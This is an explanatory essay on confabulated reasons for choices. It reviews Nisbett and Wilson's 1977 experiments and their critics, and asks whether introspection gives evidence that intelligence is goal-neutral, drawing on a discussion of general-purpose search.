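# Confabulated reasons for choices, and what they imply for the view that intelligence is goal-neutral

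## Reasons, causes and the idea of goal-neutral reasoning

People can usually say at once why they took their job. If Anna says she took hers because the office is ten minutes from her flat, most listeners will believe her, because they assume she knows how she made the choice. Psychologists have been testing that assumption since the 1970s. They have found that people sometimes explain choices they never made or name causes that had no effect, but in other studies people describe their own choosing rather well. The subject also matters to philosophy, because people often treat what reasoning feels like from the inside as evidence about what reasoning is.

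Much of the modern debate goes back to *Telling More Than We Can Know*, in which the American social psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977) began with everyday questions like the one put to Anna. They noticed that a man asked how he came up with his mother's maiden name will probably say that it just came to him, but if asked why he dislikes a colleague, he will talk easily. They did not think this was because people can observe themselves judging and choosing but not remembering. Their reasoning is easier to follow if we are first clear about what an answer like Anna's might mean.

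### Four kinds of answer

Anna may be reporting what went through her mind. She pictured herself walking to work as she read the offer, and she remembers the picture. Nobody else can say whether she had it. But her report doesn't show whether the picture affected her choice.

She may instead be making a claim about what caused her choice, namely that she would have turned the job down if the office had been an hour away. Her memory of the picture doesn't establish this, because the picture could have come to her after she had decided, and a friendly interviewer could have been what persuaded her. Testing the claim would require changing the journey while holding everything else fixed, which nobody can do with a single past decision. Experimenters approximate this by giving different versions of a choice to different people.

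Or Anna may be describing how she compared the options. She might have scored each job on pay, colleagues and travel, counted travel double and added up the scores, or she might have looked only at travel. A feature's attribute weight is how much it counts, and the choice method is the rule that turns the weights into a choice. Anna could be right that travel mattered but wrong about her method, since both methods might well have picked the same job.

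Finally, she may be justifying her choice. A short journey is a good reason to take a job, even if she hadn't thought of it until her friend asked.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) draws a slightly different distinction, between normative reasons, which favour an action, motivating reasons, which are the considerations in light of which someone acts, and reasons that merely explain the action. In its example, Othello kills Desdemona in the false belief that she has been unfaithful. Her supposed infidelity motivates him, but it cannot explain the killing because it never happened. The explanation is that he believes she was unfaithful.

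The motivating reason does not fit neatly under any of Anna's four readings, and Sandis (2015), in *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons*, uses this to criticize the psychologists. He imagines Frank, who hires Arno over Maureen because he believes Arno types faster. The belief is false, and it comes from a gender bias Frank is unaware of. Sandis holds that Frank still knows what consideration he acted on, but not why it struck him as true. On this view, a researcher who asks "why did you choose that?" and then marks the answer against a list of hidden causes is asking for the person's reason but grading the answer as a claim about causes.

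That is a fair warning about wording, and it is relevant to several of the best-known experiments. It is a weaker defense of Frank's answer as an account of causes. Frank would presumably say that he would have hired Maureen if she typed as fast as Arno, but she does type that fast and he did not hire her.

### Confabulation

To confabulate is to give a false or ungrounded explanation without intending to deceive and without noticing that one has made it up. The word comes from the Latin *fabula*, a story. According to Bortolotti's *Stranger than Fiction* (2017), a confabulator offers the story as a faithful account, whereas a liar knows that it is untrue or unsupported.

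Forgetting is different from confabulating, though it often leads to it. Doctors use the term "confabulation" primarily for patients with damaged memories. Bortolotti describes one such patient, Henry, whom she bases on a real case. Henry has been married for thirty years but says he has been married for four months. When someone asks how he can then have four children, he falsely replies that they were adopted. He confabulates because he fills the gap in his memory with a false explanation. If he had said "I don't remember", he would have forgotten without confabulating.

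Bortolotti argues that an explanation should count as confabulated when the speaker lacks grounds for it, even if it is true, because a person with no relevant evidence can still guess correctly. Some researchers have instead required that the explanation be false. Suppose Anna did choose her job for the short journey, but ten years later she remembers nothing about deciding. She thinks, without noticing that she is guessing, that people like her take jobs close to home, and says the short journey was her reason. Her explanation is true, but she has confabulated it. This possibility makes the evidence harder to interpret than it looks, since a correct explanation does not by itself show that the speaker had any special knowledge of her own choice.

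Hirstein, in *Brain Fiction*, adds the condition that the speaker should know the claim is ill-grounded. This suits patients who insist they have abilities they have plainly lost, but it fits ordinary people explaining their choices less well. As Bortolotti points out, they typically cannot access the information that would correct them, so it is hard to say they should have known better.

She also imagines three shoppers to show how little we can conclude from their words alone. Each has picked the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings and says they picked the brightest.

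- Sylvia really did believe that her pair was the brightest and chose it for that reason. She is wrong about the stockings and right about herself, so she has not confabulated.
- Roberto chose his pair because of where it lay on the table. The brightness came in only when he had to explain himself, and he is confabulating.
- Swati was also swayed by position, but she hears the question as a request for a justification. She gives a poor one, since the pairs do not differ, and makes no claim about causes at all.

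Bortolotti notes that the position of the stockings may have produced Sylvia's belief about their brightness. If so, she knows her reason but not where it came from, and her situation is much like Frank's.

### Content and process

Nisbett and Wilson relied most on the distinction between content and process. Content is what passes through the mind, such as a thought, an image or a stated aim. Process is the operation that produced that content or turned it into a choice. When a chess player looks at the board and a knight move occurs to her, the thought of the move is content. Whatever brought that move to mind ahead of thirty other legal ones is process, and she may be unable to describe it.

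Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know a great deal about themselves. A person knows facts about her past that others do not, knows what she is attending to and feeling, and knows her plans better than an observer does. But they claimed that people mistake this knowledge for direct access to their mental processes. They describe an acquaintance who insisted that he could say how he had retrieved his mother's maiden name. He said he had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was also his mother's maiden name. He had mistaken an intermediate result for the process of retrieval, because his account did not explain how he had come up with his uncle's surname.

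The issue here is introspective access, which is knowledge of one's own mental states or processes by a route that outside observers lack. The usual example in its favour is pain, which people seem to know differently and better in themselves than in others. In *Self-Knowledge*, a research review, Wilson and Dunn (2004) keep the distinction drawn in 1977. They argue that introspection reveals some current thoughts and feelings but cannot reach nonconscious processes, however hard a person tries. People instead infer those processes, filling the gaps with a coherent story about themselves.

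The distinction between content and process is less clear than this suggests. Sandis points out that Wilson himself later called it "not very tenable" and replaced it with one between a conscious self and an "adaptive unconscious". The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists some intermediate operations that people can introspect, such as rehearsing items in memory and shifting attention during a visual search. Introspection may not even be a single faculty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on introspection describes Eric Schwitzgebel's view that people judge their own minds by a shifting mixture of methods that depends on the occasion. If that is right, introspective access has to be established case by case, and a person could have access to the weight she gave to travel but not to the effect of a friendly interviewer.

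The distinction is still a useful reminder that a thought did not necessarily produce a choice just because it came first and the chooser remembers it clearly.

### Why a quick, confident answer proves little

People talk easily about their choices but haltingly about their memories. Nisbett and Wilson's explanation was that people have plenty of causal theories about choice. A causal theory is a general belief about what usually causes what, and a person can apply it to her own behaviour without looking inward. For example, a man who is asked why he enjoyed a party might say that he liked the people there. He may have reached this answer by asking himself why people in general enjoy parties, then quickly checking that his worst enemies had not been in the room. The check uses private knowledge, but a stranger could have offered the same explanation. Few people have any theory of how they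 recall surnames, so they have nothing to say about it.

In 1977, Nisbett and Wilson proposed, as a conjecture open to test, that people feel sure of an explanation when there are few candidate causes and when those causes are easy to notice or recall, are plausible, and have gone together with the outcome before. All of these conditions could hold even if the supposed cause had no effect on that occasion. Nisbett and Wilson added that people seldom get feedback that would shake their confidence. For example, an insomniac who blames stress can always find some in his life, and if he sleeps well during a very stressful week, he can decide that the stress must have exhausted him.

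Social expectation probably also plays a part. Keeling, in *Confabulation and rational obligations for self-knowledge*, argues that people confabulate because they want to have met an obligation to explain their attitudes by citing the reasons that moved them. Saying "I have no idea" when asked why one has just accepted a job sounds like a failing, unlike saying it when asked about the origin of one's surname. Keeling thinks confabulation gives some reason to believe, rather than doubt, that people have a distinctive way of knowing why they hold their attitudes.

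So Anna's fluency is what we would expect whether she had observed her choice being made or had worked out a likely story a second earlier. The details of what people say also seem to fit both explanations. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) compared the reasons people gave for their real choices with those they gave for choices that experimenters had secretly swapped, and found very few differences.

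### One ability, many goals

One Saturday, a woman plans a shopping trip, works out an attack in a chess game and arranges a surprise party for her brother. The goals have almost nothing in common, but the work feels much the same each time. She keeps the goal in mind, identifies the obstacles, deals with the difficult part first and then fills in the rest. It feels to her like a single ability that she applies to different goals.

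General-purpose search is an ability of this kind. It takes any of a wide range of goals and returns a plan for reaching it. This definition follows *What's General-Purpose Search* (johnswentworth, 2022), an essay on the online forum LessWrong that asks whether such a process will appear in trained machine-learning systems. The essay begins with a human example, a man called Benito whose job included finding housing for thirteen people at two days' notice, setting moderation policies for a website and shipping books abroad in time for Christmas. He did most of these tasks only once, and did them decently. Search in this sense covers only planning, not gathering information or carrying out the plan, and nobody expects it to solve every possible problem.

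The shopping trip shows how one procedure might handle so much variety. The woman has a dozen shops to choose from but hardly any free hours, so she ignores the shops at first and finds a free slot in her calendar. She then picks a shop near wherever she will be. When she remembers that the frozen food has to go straight home, she moves the trip to the end of the day. This technique, called problem relaxation, involves dropping most of the constraints, solving for the tightest one and then putting the others back. She can also use it in chess, by asking where her queen would have to stand to give mate if no enemy piece could interfere, and then considering the pieces that can. She can settle the time first when planning the party too, because that habit depends on her crowded week and hardly at all on what she wants to do with the hours. johnswentworth adds that the shopper's reasoning is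 mostly subconscious.

Reasoning is goal-neutral if its machinery stays the same whatever goal it serves, so that one could swap the goal, or retarget the reasoning, without rebuilding the rest. Route-finding software is a clear case, because the same code finds a route to any destination the user enters. Goal-neutrality is a stronger condition than general-purpose search, which is defined only by what goes in and what comes out. Oliver Sourbut, commenting on the essay, objected that this definition seems to include a standard matrix formula for fitting a line to data, which weighs no alternatives. A mind that switched between separate planners for errands, board games and dealing with people could also accept many goals and return good plans, even though its machinery would change with the goal.

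People can sincerely and confidently describe their own reasoning when they have observed none of the process and are relying on a plausible theory of how minds work. "I used the same ability each time" is a claim about that process. Feeling a single ability at work in the shopping, the chess and the party may therefore not be good evidence that human intelligence is goal-neutral in its construction and so could serve almost any aim.

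## Nisbett and Wilson: people miss what influenced their choices

People may describe their own thinking from theory, having observed little of it. This suspicion comes largely from experiments that Nisbett and Wilson ran or collected for their 1977 paper. In most of them, experimenters gave different people different versions of a situation and then asked what had affected their responses. An answer was wrong if it left out something that had affected the responses or included something that hadn't.

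### Four identical pairs of stockings

Nisbett and Wilson found their best-known result by accident, while trying unsuccessfully to vary how some garments smelled. Interviewers in a shop, posing as consumer researchers, asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and why. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. When 378 people judged four different nightgowns, they also tended to favor those on the right. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer asked whether it could have affected their choice, almost everyone said no, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer.

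Like Bortolotti's Sylvia, a shopper could be wrong about the stockings but right about herself, depending on how position affected her choice. Nisbett and Wilson were not sure how it did, but they suggested that shoppers had carried over a habit of looking around before choosing, which favours whatever they see last. In *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), the psychologists Newell and Shanks based an objection on much the same idea. They credited the objection's main point to Smith and Miller's 1978 reply to the 1977 paper.

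Suppose a shopper compares four pairs of stockings from left to right and prefers each new pair if it is no worse than the one before. None is worse, so she switches each time and ends up with the fourth. She judged quality at every step, so Newell and Shanks think she is right to name quality as her reason and to deny that position swayed her. They compare her to a woman who looks at apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. Nobody would say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced that woman's choice.

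Newell and Shanks argue that researchers testing awareness should ask about the information a person used at the moment of choice, not about where it came from. Someone who orders spinach because she thinks it is healthy knows why she ordered it, even if she has forgotten that the belief came from her mother. By this standard, the interviewer should have asked the shoppers whether they had compared the pairs one after another. He did not, so nobody knows whether they could have described how they chose.

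Still, the shoppers' answers were false. A shopper who followed the rule found no difference between the pairs and took the last one, but she told the interviewer that it was better. If he had laid the stockings out in the opposite order, she would probably have praised a pair she had passed over. The apartment hunter would also be mistaken if she insisted that seeing the place last made no difference. The rule can't describe every shopper, because anyone who followed it strictly would choose the right-most pair, and some chose the left-most. But the objection does remove the need to suppose a mysterious preference for the right-hand side. A shopper may have known how she was comparing the pairs, and missed only how that method affects the choice when all the pairs are the same.

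*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), an article in the journal *Philosophy*, rejects any use of the stocking case against introspection. It argues that critics should ask whether people know their decision process itself, not whether they know its psychological causes. It also argues that critics confuse introspection with reasoning about a decision or looking back on it. In the stocking study, for example, a shopper may have been aware of feeling the fabric, wavering between two pairs and settling on one, but the interviewer asked only why they had chosen that pair, and only after they had chosen it.

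Nisbett and Wilson made a similar concession in 1977. They wrote that their studies could not show that people are never able to observe their own processes, because showing this would require interrupting people in the middle of a choice and coaching them in how to attend to it. But the article defends introspection partly by lowering the standard it has to meet. When Anna's friend asks why she took her job, he wants to know what made the difference, and she can be vividly aware of having wavered without knowing that. A process is also hard to separate so cleanly from its causes. If the order of the pairs tipped the comparison, it did so while the shopper was comparing, so a shopper who had observed the whole process should have had some inkling of the order's effect.

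In *Degraded conditions*, a commentary on the 2014 review, the philosopher Louise Antony (2014) asks why the shoppers did not mention a rule if they were following one. Her answer is that the experiment gave them nothing to report. Four identical pairs offer no good reason to prefer any one of them, so whatever reason a shopper gives will be wrong. She compares this to testing colour vision in low light, where a poor result is little evidence of how well people see colours by day. Introspection may be reliable when people do choose for a reason, and they may fall back on theorizing only when they look inward and find nothing. The stocking study cannot rule this out, but her objection applies less easily to some of the other experiments.

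### Word pairs and a swinging cord

In one study, 81 psychology students memorized pairs of words and then gave the first word that came to mind for various prompts. The experimenters had chosen eight of the pairs to make particular answers more likely. For example, they expected students who had learned "ocean-moon" to say "Tide" more often when asked to name a detergent. All eight pairs had the intended effect, and on average they doubled the share of target answers from 10% to 20%. The experimenters then immediately asked the students why they had given each answer. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned one as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it or that they liked the box.

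Some participants were probably right. If 10% would have given the target answer anyway, then about half of those who gave it after learning the word pairs would have done so without them. Even a student influenced by "ocean-moon" might not have thought of Tide if his mother had bought another brand. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that their stimuli may often have been necessary for a response but not sufficient, so the cause a participant named could have been the more important one.

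When the experimenters asked specifically about the word pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably affected their answers. To see whether this was real awareness, Nisbett and Wilson calculated an "awareness ratio" for each target word. They divided the number of students who reported an influence by an estimate of the number actually influenced. To get that estimate, they took the number who gave the target answer after learning the pair and subtracted the number who gave it without having learned the pair.

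In an invented example, forty students learn the word pair "ocean-moon" and forty do not. Twelve of those who learned it say "Tide", compared with four of the others, so the pair produced about eight extra answers. If two students report that the pair influenced them, the ratio of reported to actual influence is 2/8, or 25%. If all twelve report an influence, the ratio is 12/8, or 150%, and about four of them must be mistaken, because they would have said "Tide" anyway.

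The actual ratios ranged from 0 to 244%. For some words, nobody reported an influence that existed, and for others, many more students reported one than the pair can have affected. Nisbett and Wilson took this as a reason to doubt that the students who reported an influence were aware of it. The inference is plausible, but the ratio is a crude measure. Even if all 81 students had learned a given pair, a rise of ten percentage points would mean only about eight extra answers, so two or three more reports would change the ratio a good deal. A ratio of 100% would not prove the reports accurate either, since the students who reported an influence might not be the ones who were influenced.

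An experiment from 1931 better shows whether a correct report could be a guess. The psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from the ceiling in a laboratory strewn with poles, clamps, pliers and extension cords, and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart to reach one while holding the other. People easily found some solutions, such as lengthening one cord with an extension cord, and each time Maier told them to do it a different way. Most did not think of tying a weight to one cord and swinging it like a pendulum. After they had been stuck for several minutes, Maier, who was wandering around the room, casually set a cord in motion. They typically thought of the pendulum within 45 seconds. When he asked how they got the idea, though, they said that it had just dawned on them or that it was the only thing left. A psychology professor reported that an image of monkeys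 swinging from trees had appeared at the same moment as the solution.

When Maier kept pressing them, slightly less than a third of the participants mentioned the moving cord. Before moving the cord, Maier had given some people another hint by twirling a weight on a cord, which he had found didn't help. All of them said this useless hint had helped and denied that the moving cord had played any part. A weight on a cord looks more like the solution than a swaying cord does, so someone trying to work out what must have helped would pick it. The people who correctly named the moving cord may also have inferred what helped them rather than known it, having seen no more plausible hint.

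Maier's result is harder for Antony to explain away than the stocking study, because his participants had a real cause to report and had seen it less than a minute earlier. It does not quite contradict her, since her claim is about reasons and a hint is not a reason. The participants knew their reason for using the pendulum, which was that it would bring the far cord within reach, but they did not know what had given them the idea. Nisbett and Wilson also point out that Maier used only one type of problem, a spatial one, and that people may find spatial reasoning especially hard to put into words.

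### Pills, shocks and sleep

Participants in Nisbett's own earlier work had also failed to mention what influenced them. In a 1966 experiment, he and Stanley Schachter gave people electric shocks of steadily increasing strength. Some had first taken a placebo pill that they were told would cause palpitations, irregular breathing, trembling hands and butterflies in the stomach, the symptoms people usually report when they receive shocks. The experimenters expected this group to blame the pill for the symptoms and so mind the shocks less. The group did accept four times as much current as people who could blame only the shocks.

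Interviewers then asked the pill-takers why they had taken more shock than average. A typical answer was that the participant had built radios at 13 or 14 and had perhaps got used to electric shock. Only 3 of 12 said they had attributed their symptoms to the pill. When the interviewer explained the theory, participants typically found it very interesting and thought many people probably would reason that way, but said that as far as they could tell, they had not.

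The other nine may have been telling the truth. The result shows that the story about the pill raised people's tolerance, but not that they reasoned as the experimenters' theory supposed. Smith and Miller suggest that the 1977 paper served to protect that theory. Experiments on how people explain their own arousal had changed what participants did but not how they described themselves, which is a problem for the theory unless people can't report the reasoning involved. Nisbett and Wilson's answer was that, whatever the process was, something about the pill set it off, and the participants left the pill out of their explanations. That is a good answer as long as the pill really had the effect.

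In a companion study it may not have. In 1970, Michael Storms and Nisbett gave insomniacs a placebo to take before bed. Those who believed it would arouse them reported getting to sleep 28% faster than on earlier nights, supposedly because they blamed the pill rather than their worries for their racing hearts. Those who believed it would relax them reported taking 42% longer. Asked why their sleep had changed, the faster sleepers mentioned an exam that had gone well or trouble with a girlfriend that was clearing up. Almost all of them insisted that they had forgotten about the pills after taking them.

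Kellogg and Baron (1975), in *Attribution theory, insomnia, and the reverse placebo effect*, repeated the study with 42 insomniacs and a measure of sleep they considered more accurate. Participants given the same treatment as Storms and Nisbett's arousal group did not fall asleep faster. They showed an ordinary placebo reaction instead, and Kellogg and Baron wrote that their results "cast suspicion on the original finding". Bootzin, Herman and Nicassio (1976), in *The power of suggestion*, repeated it with 48 insomniacs, who also responded in the direction the pill's description suggested. Nisbett and Wilson described the sleep study in their 1977 review without mentioning either paper, though both had already been published.

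The failure matters because the insomniacs' only supposed mistake was overlooking the pill's effect. If the pill did not help them sleep, they were right to leave it out, and the exam may well have been the true explanation. The sleep study's failure does not refute the shock study, but it leaves less evidence for the conclusion that both were meant to support.

### Causes reversed and causes imagined

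The 1977 paper also contains a study in which some people appear to have got cause and effect backwards. Students watched one of two versions of an interview with a college teacher who spoke English with a European accent. He was pleasant and enthusiastic in one version, and rigid, intolerant and distrustful of his students in the other. His appearance, accent and mannerisms were essentially the same in both, yet most students who saw the warm version found them attractive, and most who saw the cold version found them irritating. This is a halo effect, in which a general opinion of someone affects judgments of their particular features.

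The experimenters asked some students whether their liking for the teacher had influenced these ratings, and students who had seen either version strongly denied it. They asked others whether his accent, appearance and mannerisms had influenced how much they liked him. Those who had seen the cold version said all three had lowered their opinion of him.

Nisbett and Wilson's conclusion that these students had cause and effect exactly backwards is a little too strong. Once the teacher's coldness had made his accent grating, the accent could have made him even less likeable, and comparing the two groups does not rule this out. But many of the students must have been wrong to deny that their liking had affected their ratings. They also had a good reason to dislike the cold teacher, so we can't object that they had nothing to find by introspection.

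In other experiments, people reported influences that had no measurable effect. In one, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken woman accidentally lets her baby drown while bathing her. Some read the original, and others read versions that left out a description of the baby's messy crib, a physical description of the baby, or both. The cuts made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the scene, with average ratings less than a tenth of a point apart on a seven-point scale. But 86% of those who had read about the crib said the passage had increased the scene's impact. Two thirds of those who had read the description of the baby thought it had made a difference, and most of these said it had increased the impact.

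An average can hide opposite effects on individuals. If the description of the baby made the scene more moving for some readers and less moving for others, the effects would cancel out, and some students did report that it weakened the scene. Cancellation can't explain the mismatch for the crib, because nearly everyone reported an effect in the same direction. A more serious worry, which Nisbett and Wilson raise themselves, is that the question may have led students to report an effect, since an experimenter who asks how a passage affected you presumably thinks that it did.

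People did not accept every such suggestion, however. In another study, 90 students watched a documentary, some with a power saw running in the hall outside and some with the picture out of focus. Neither disturbance had any detectable effect on their ratings of the film. In the noise group, 55% said the saw had lowered at least one of their ratings, but only 27% of the poor-focus group said the same about the focus. Nisbett and Wilson describe the answers about focus as the only reasonably accurate ones in these studies.

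### What the experiments can show

Nisbett and Wilson say they picked these situations largely because they expected people to be wrong about them, so the number of errors is weak evidence of how often people are wrong about their choices in ordinary life. They add that most of the things they expected to influence people had no effect, and many that they expected not to matter did. So the psychologists, who were working from theory, did no better than the participants, who were supposed to be looking inward.

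They also admit that some participants may have known what had influenced them and denied it for fear of looking silly. The worried glances make this a real possibility for the stockings. It is less likely for the word pairs, since thinking of "ocean-moon" is nothing to be ashamed of, and a third of the students did accept an influence when asked. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, make this objection much more forcefully. They argue that the evidence does not hold up under an analysis of demand characteristics, the cues from which participants work out what an experimenter wants. They also call the 1977 review of earlier research selective, and its treatment of the sleep study supports that criticism.

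Comparing groups has a further problem. In *Self-reports on mental processes*, Nihm (1984) says the ideal way to "prove" that people lack insight into themselves is to show each person only one version of a situation, conceal what varies between versions, and then ask people to identify it. A student who has seen only the cold teacher cannot know what she would have thought of the same accent in a warm one. The experimenters know only because they have another group's ratings. Smith and Miller similarly object that the 1977 paper defines causes in a way that makes them inaccessible to participants.

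Defending everyday explanations this way means conceding a lot, though. Anna also saw only one version of her decision, so she cannot have observed that she would have turned down a job an hour from home. She must have got that belief from somewhere else.

### Answering from causal theories

Nisbett and Wilson propose that when people say how something affected them, they rely on a causal theory, judging how plausible it is that a thing of that kind would have that kind of effect. They draw on work by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman on how people estimate probabilities. When people judge whether a man is a librarian, they consider how closely he matches their stereotype of librarians and ignore how many librarians there are. Similarly, people believe that one thing caused another when the two seem to match.

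Some of the theories are explicit rules, as when a driver says she stopped because the light was changing. Others are unstated cultural assumptions, such as that people like receiving flowers. Others come from personal observation, as when a golfer notices that he is grouchy whenever he fails to break 100, though Nisbett and Wilson suspect that people rarely spot such patterns unless a theory has already led them to expect one. When people have no theory, they can improvise by looking for some association between the supposed cause and the effect.

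This would explain why the mistakes were so reasonable. Knit and weave, unlike a place on the table, are good reasons to prefer a pair of stockings. A filthy crib seems to belong in a tragic story, and a power saw is an obvious reason not to enjoy a film. If people were observing their own thinking but doing it poorly, we might expect some strange mistakes as well, but nearly all the mistakes in the 1977 paper are ones a sensible stranger could have made.

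The account also predicts which influences people will miss. They should overlook the order in which they see things, because it seems absurd that this could affect a judgment of quality. They should overlook things that didn't happen, such as a colleague never being friendly. They should also overlook tones of voice and postures, because they have few words for them, and small causes of large effects. Bibb Latané and John Darley found that the more people overhear what sounds like an epileptic seizure in another room, the less likely any one of them is to help. They asked their participants about this in every way they could think of, but the participants kept saying that the presence of others had not influenced them. Explanations should also become more stereotyped over time, as people forget which influences were present and use theory to infer the likely ones.

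People are often right about what influenced them. If a stranger walks up to a man, hits him and walks away, the man will say that he dislikes the stranger because of the blow, and he will be correct. The blow was hard to miss, it is a plausible reason for disliking someone, and there was no other likely cause. Nisbett and Wilson thought that errors typically come from applying a reasonable causal theory to a case it does not fit, and they never claimed that most such theories are false.

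Their bolder claim was that correct answers also come from causal theories, but the experiments are less decisive on this point. They show that people often leave out an influence they met moments earlier and offer something plausible in its place. This doesn't establish that the man who was hit is also relying on a theory. Smith and Miller object that the position is unfalsifiable, and it would be if every report, right or wrong, were counted as the product of a theory. Nisbett and Wilson do allow it to be tested, by checking whether people explain their own choices any better than outsiders who know only the general facts of the situation.

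## Do choosers know more than outside observers? Tests from 1977 and 2025

A stranger who hears that Anna took a job ten minutes from her flat will probably guess that she wanted a short journey. An observer comparison tests whether choosers like Anna can identify the influences on their choices more accurately than outsiders can. Researchers find out what influenced a choice, ask the chooser to name it, and ask outsiders to guess. If the outsiders are as accurate as the choosers, even a perfect report is no evidence of introspective access.

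Nisbett and Wilson wanted to make this the standard test of awareness. They thought psychologists' usual test, which counted people as aware of an influence if they reported it correctly, was far too generous. They had already described the word-pair study to people who had not taken part. Those people tended to expect an influence from the same pairs that the students had named, and neither group's answers matched the real effects. In another study, Nisbett and Wilson asked 75 students to predict how much electric shock they would accept in an experiment. Some of the students read a description promising that the shocks would do no permanent damage, and most of them said the promise had affected their prediction, usually by raising it. Students who had not read the promise thought it would have raised theirs, but it actually made no difference to the predictions.

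Comparing choosers with outside observers is better at detecting introspective access than at ruling it out. If both groups are right, the choosers may still have observed their own thinking while the outsiders guessed. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* argues for a similar reason that similarity between the groups is confounded as evidence against access. Shared mistakes are stronger evidence against it, because someone who had observed her own choosing would have no obvious reason to make the same mistakes as a stranger.

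### Judging a job applicant

Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 paper describes an experiment that Nisbett and Bellows designed to compare choosers with outside observers. Women read a long file on someone applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre, including a letter of recommendation and a report of her interview. The experimenters varied five things. Some files described the applicant as physically attractive, while others didn't mention her looks. Some said she had superb academic credentials, some said she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, and some said she had been in a serious car accident. Some readers also expected to meet her, while others expected to meet a different applicant.

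The readers rated how much they liked the applicant and how sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she seemed. Then they said how much each fact had influenced each rating. To find a fact's true effect, the experimenters took the average rating from readers who had been given it and subtracted the average from those who had not. The observers read no file and answered short questions, such as how knowing that someone was quite attractive would influence how much they liked that person.

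The experimenters then calculated correlations between these sets of numbers. A correlation of 1 means two sets rise and fall exactly together, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one rises exactly as the other falls.

| Judgment | Readers' reports and true effects | Readers' reports and observers' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .94 | .99 |
| Sympathy | .14 | .84 |
| Flexibility | .11 | .77 |
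| Liking | −.31 | .89 |

The observers' answers correlated .98 with the true effects on intelligence. On the other three judgments they did about as badly as the readers.

Nisbett and Bellows had predicted this split. They expected both groups to be right about intelligence because people broadly agree about what makes someone seem intelligent. They chose some of the facts because their effects on the other judgments were surprising. For example, earlier research had found that people give better ratings to someone they expect to meet. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that readers and observers were drawing on the same causal theories, which were accurate for intelligence but not for the other judgments.

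The agreement between the two groups is striking, but each of these correlations compares only five pairs of averages, one for each fact. A single fact with a large and obvious effect, such as superb credentials on a rating of intelligence, could produce most of a correlation of .94. With so few pairs, a correlation of .11 could also occur by chance even if people were moderately accurate.

The two groups could also have agreed without sharing theories. The observers were answering questions about themselves, so an observer could have pictured the applicant and noticed her own reaction. Johansson and colleagues mention that such comparisons are still harder to interpret because of a later debate over whether people understand one another through theories or by simulating one another's minds. Imagining the applicant might explain why the two groups gave similar answers, but the readers' answers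 about liking would still be wrong.

### Right about oneself but wrong on average

Smith and Miller objected in 1978 that Nisbett and Bellows had used the wrong statistics. Averages show how a fact affected readers as a group, but the question is whether each reader knew how it affected her.

In an invented example, four women read that the applicant spilled coffee. The spill makes Beth and Carla like her two points more and Dina and Ewa like her two points less. All four also assume that clumsiness counts against a candidate, so each reports an effect one point lower than the real one. An observer who shares the assumption guesses that the spill made all four women like the applicant one point less.

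| | Effect of the spill on liking | Reader's report | Observer's guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beth | +2 | +1 | −1 |
| Carla | +2 | +1 | −1 |
| Dina | −2 | −3 | −1 |
| Ewa | −2 | −3 | −1 |
| Average | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The readers' and the observer's averages are identical and equally wrong, as in the 1977 results. But all four readers know which way the spill moved them, while the observer gets the direction wrong for Beth and Carla.

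This result depends partly on the shared assumption. If the four women had reported their effects exactly, their average report would have been 0, which is correct. So averaging can hide that choosers know more than observers, but averaging alone can't explain why the readers' average reports about liking were so far off.

Smith and Miller obtained the original data and compared each reader's ratings with her own reports. *In Search of Introspection* (MacCoun, 1983), a master's thesis that reviews the dispute, reports that they found small but significant correlations. Readers who named a fact as influential tended to have given above-average ratings. Smith and Miller called this clear evidence of access, which seems too strong. Each reader rated the applicant only once, so nobody could calculate how the spill had affected any one reader's ratings. A reader who liked the applicant for some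 other reason could have noticed her own high rating and concluded that the credentials must have helped. That would produce the same correlation without any introspection.

To find out what influences one particular person, researchers need her to judge many cases. The drawback, according to Nisbett and his co-author Ross, is that she can then notice a pattern in her own answers, just as an outsider could, and report it.

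MacCoun describes a study of this kind that the psychologist Peter White ran in 1980. Participants rated how much they liked 32 fictitious people and said how much each piece of information had affected them. Some reported this straight after each judgment and others a week later. White scored each participant separately, and those who reported immediately were more accurate on three of five traits. The difference disappeared when he analysed the results across participants, as Nisbett had.

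White took this to mean that people report more accurately while they still remember making the judgment. But *A constructive replication of White's alleged refutation of Nisbett and Wilson* (1987) found no evidence for that in either a reanalysis of White's data or a new version of the experiment with 51 undergraduates.

Other studies from the period also had conflicting results. MacCoun describes one from 1981 in which Wright and Rip had 140 high school students and their parents rank 32 imaginary colleges. Each person then explained their own ranking and estimated what had mattered to the other members of the family. People described their own rankings better than their relatives did, even though the relatives had done the same task and had known them for years. In a second experiment, people who had relied heavily on features that were not supposed to matter gave less accurate reports,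 as Nisbett and Wilson would have expected.

Weiss and Brown got the opposite result with moods. Women recorded their mood every day for two months, along with things that might affect it, such as the weather and the day of the week. At the end, their views of what had affected their mood differed greatly from the statistical estimates and were almost identical to observers' views. This doesn't directly contradict Wright and Rip, because a mood is not a choice, and working out what affected it requires keeping track of dozens of days.

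Johansson and colleagues describe how this line of research stalled. They quote White's 1987 conclusion that the claim about introspective access was "at present untestable", because nobody could establish how much it contributed to a report. White thought further refinements would probably be pointless.

### An accurate report from a borrowed theory

Beauvois and Cambon (1997), in *On-line versus memory-based orientations and self-report validity*, gave 96 business students a description of the job applicant that kept three of the original facts: the credentials, the coffee and the accident. They asked half the students to imagine being a personnel director and form an overall impression, and the rest to memorize as many details as they could. All of them then made the same four judgments and said what had influenced them.

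Three facts and four judgments made twelve effects to report. The correlation between reported and real effects was only .25 among students who had formed an impression, compared with .97 among those who had memorized the file.

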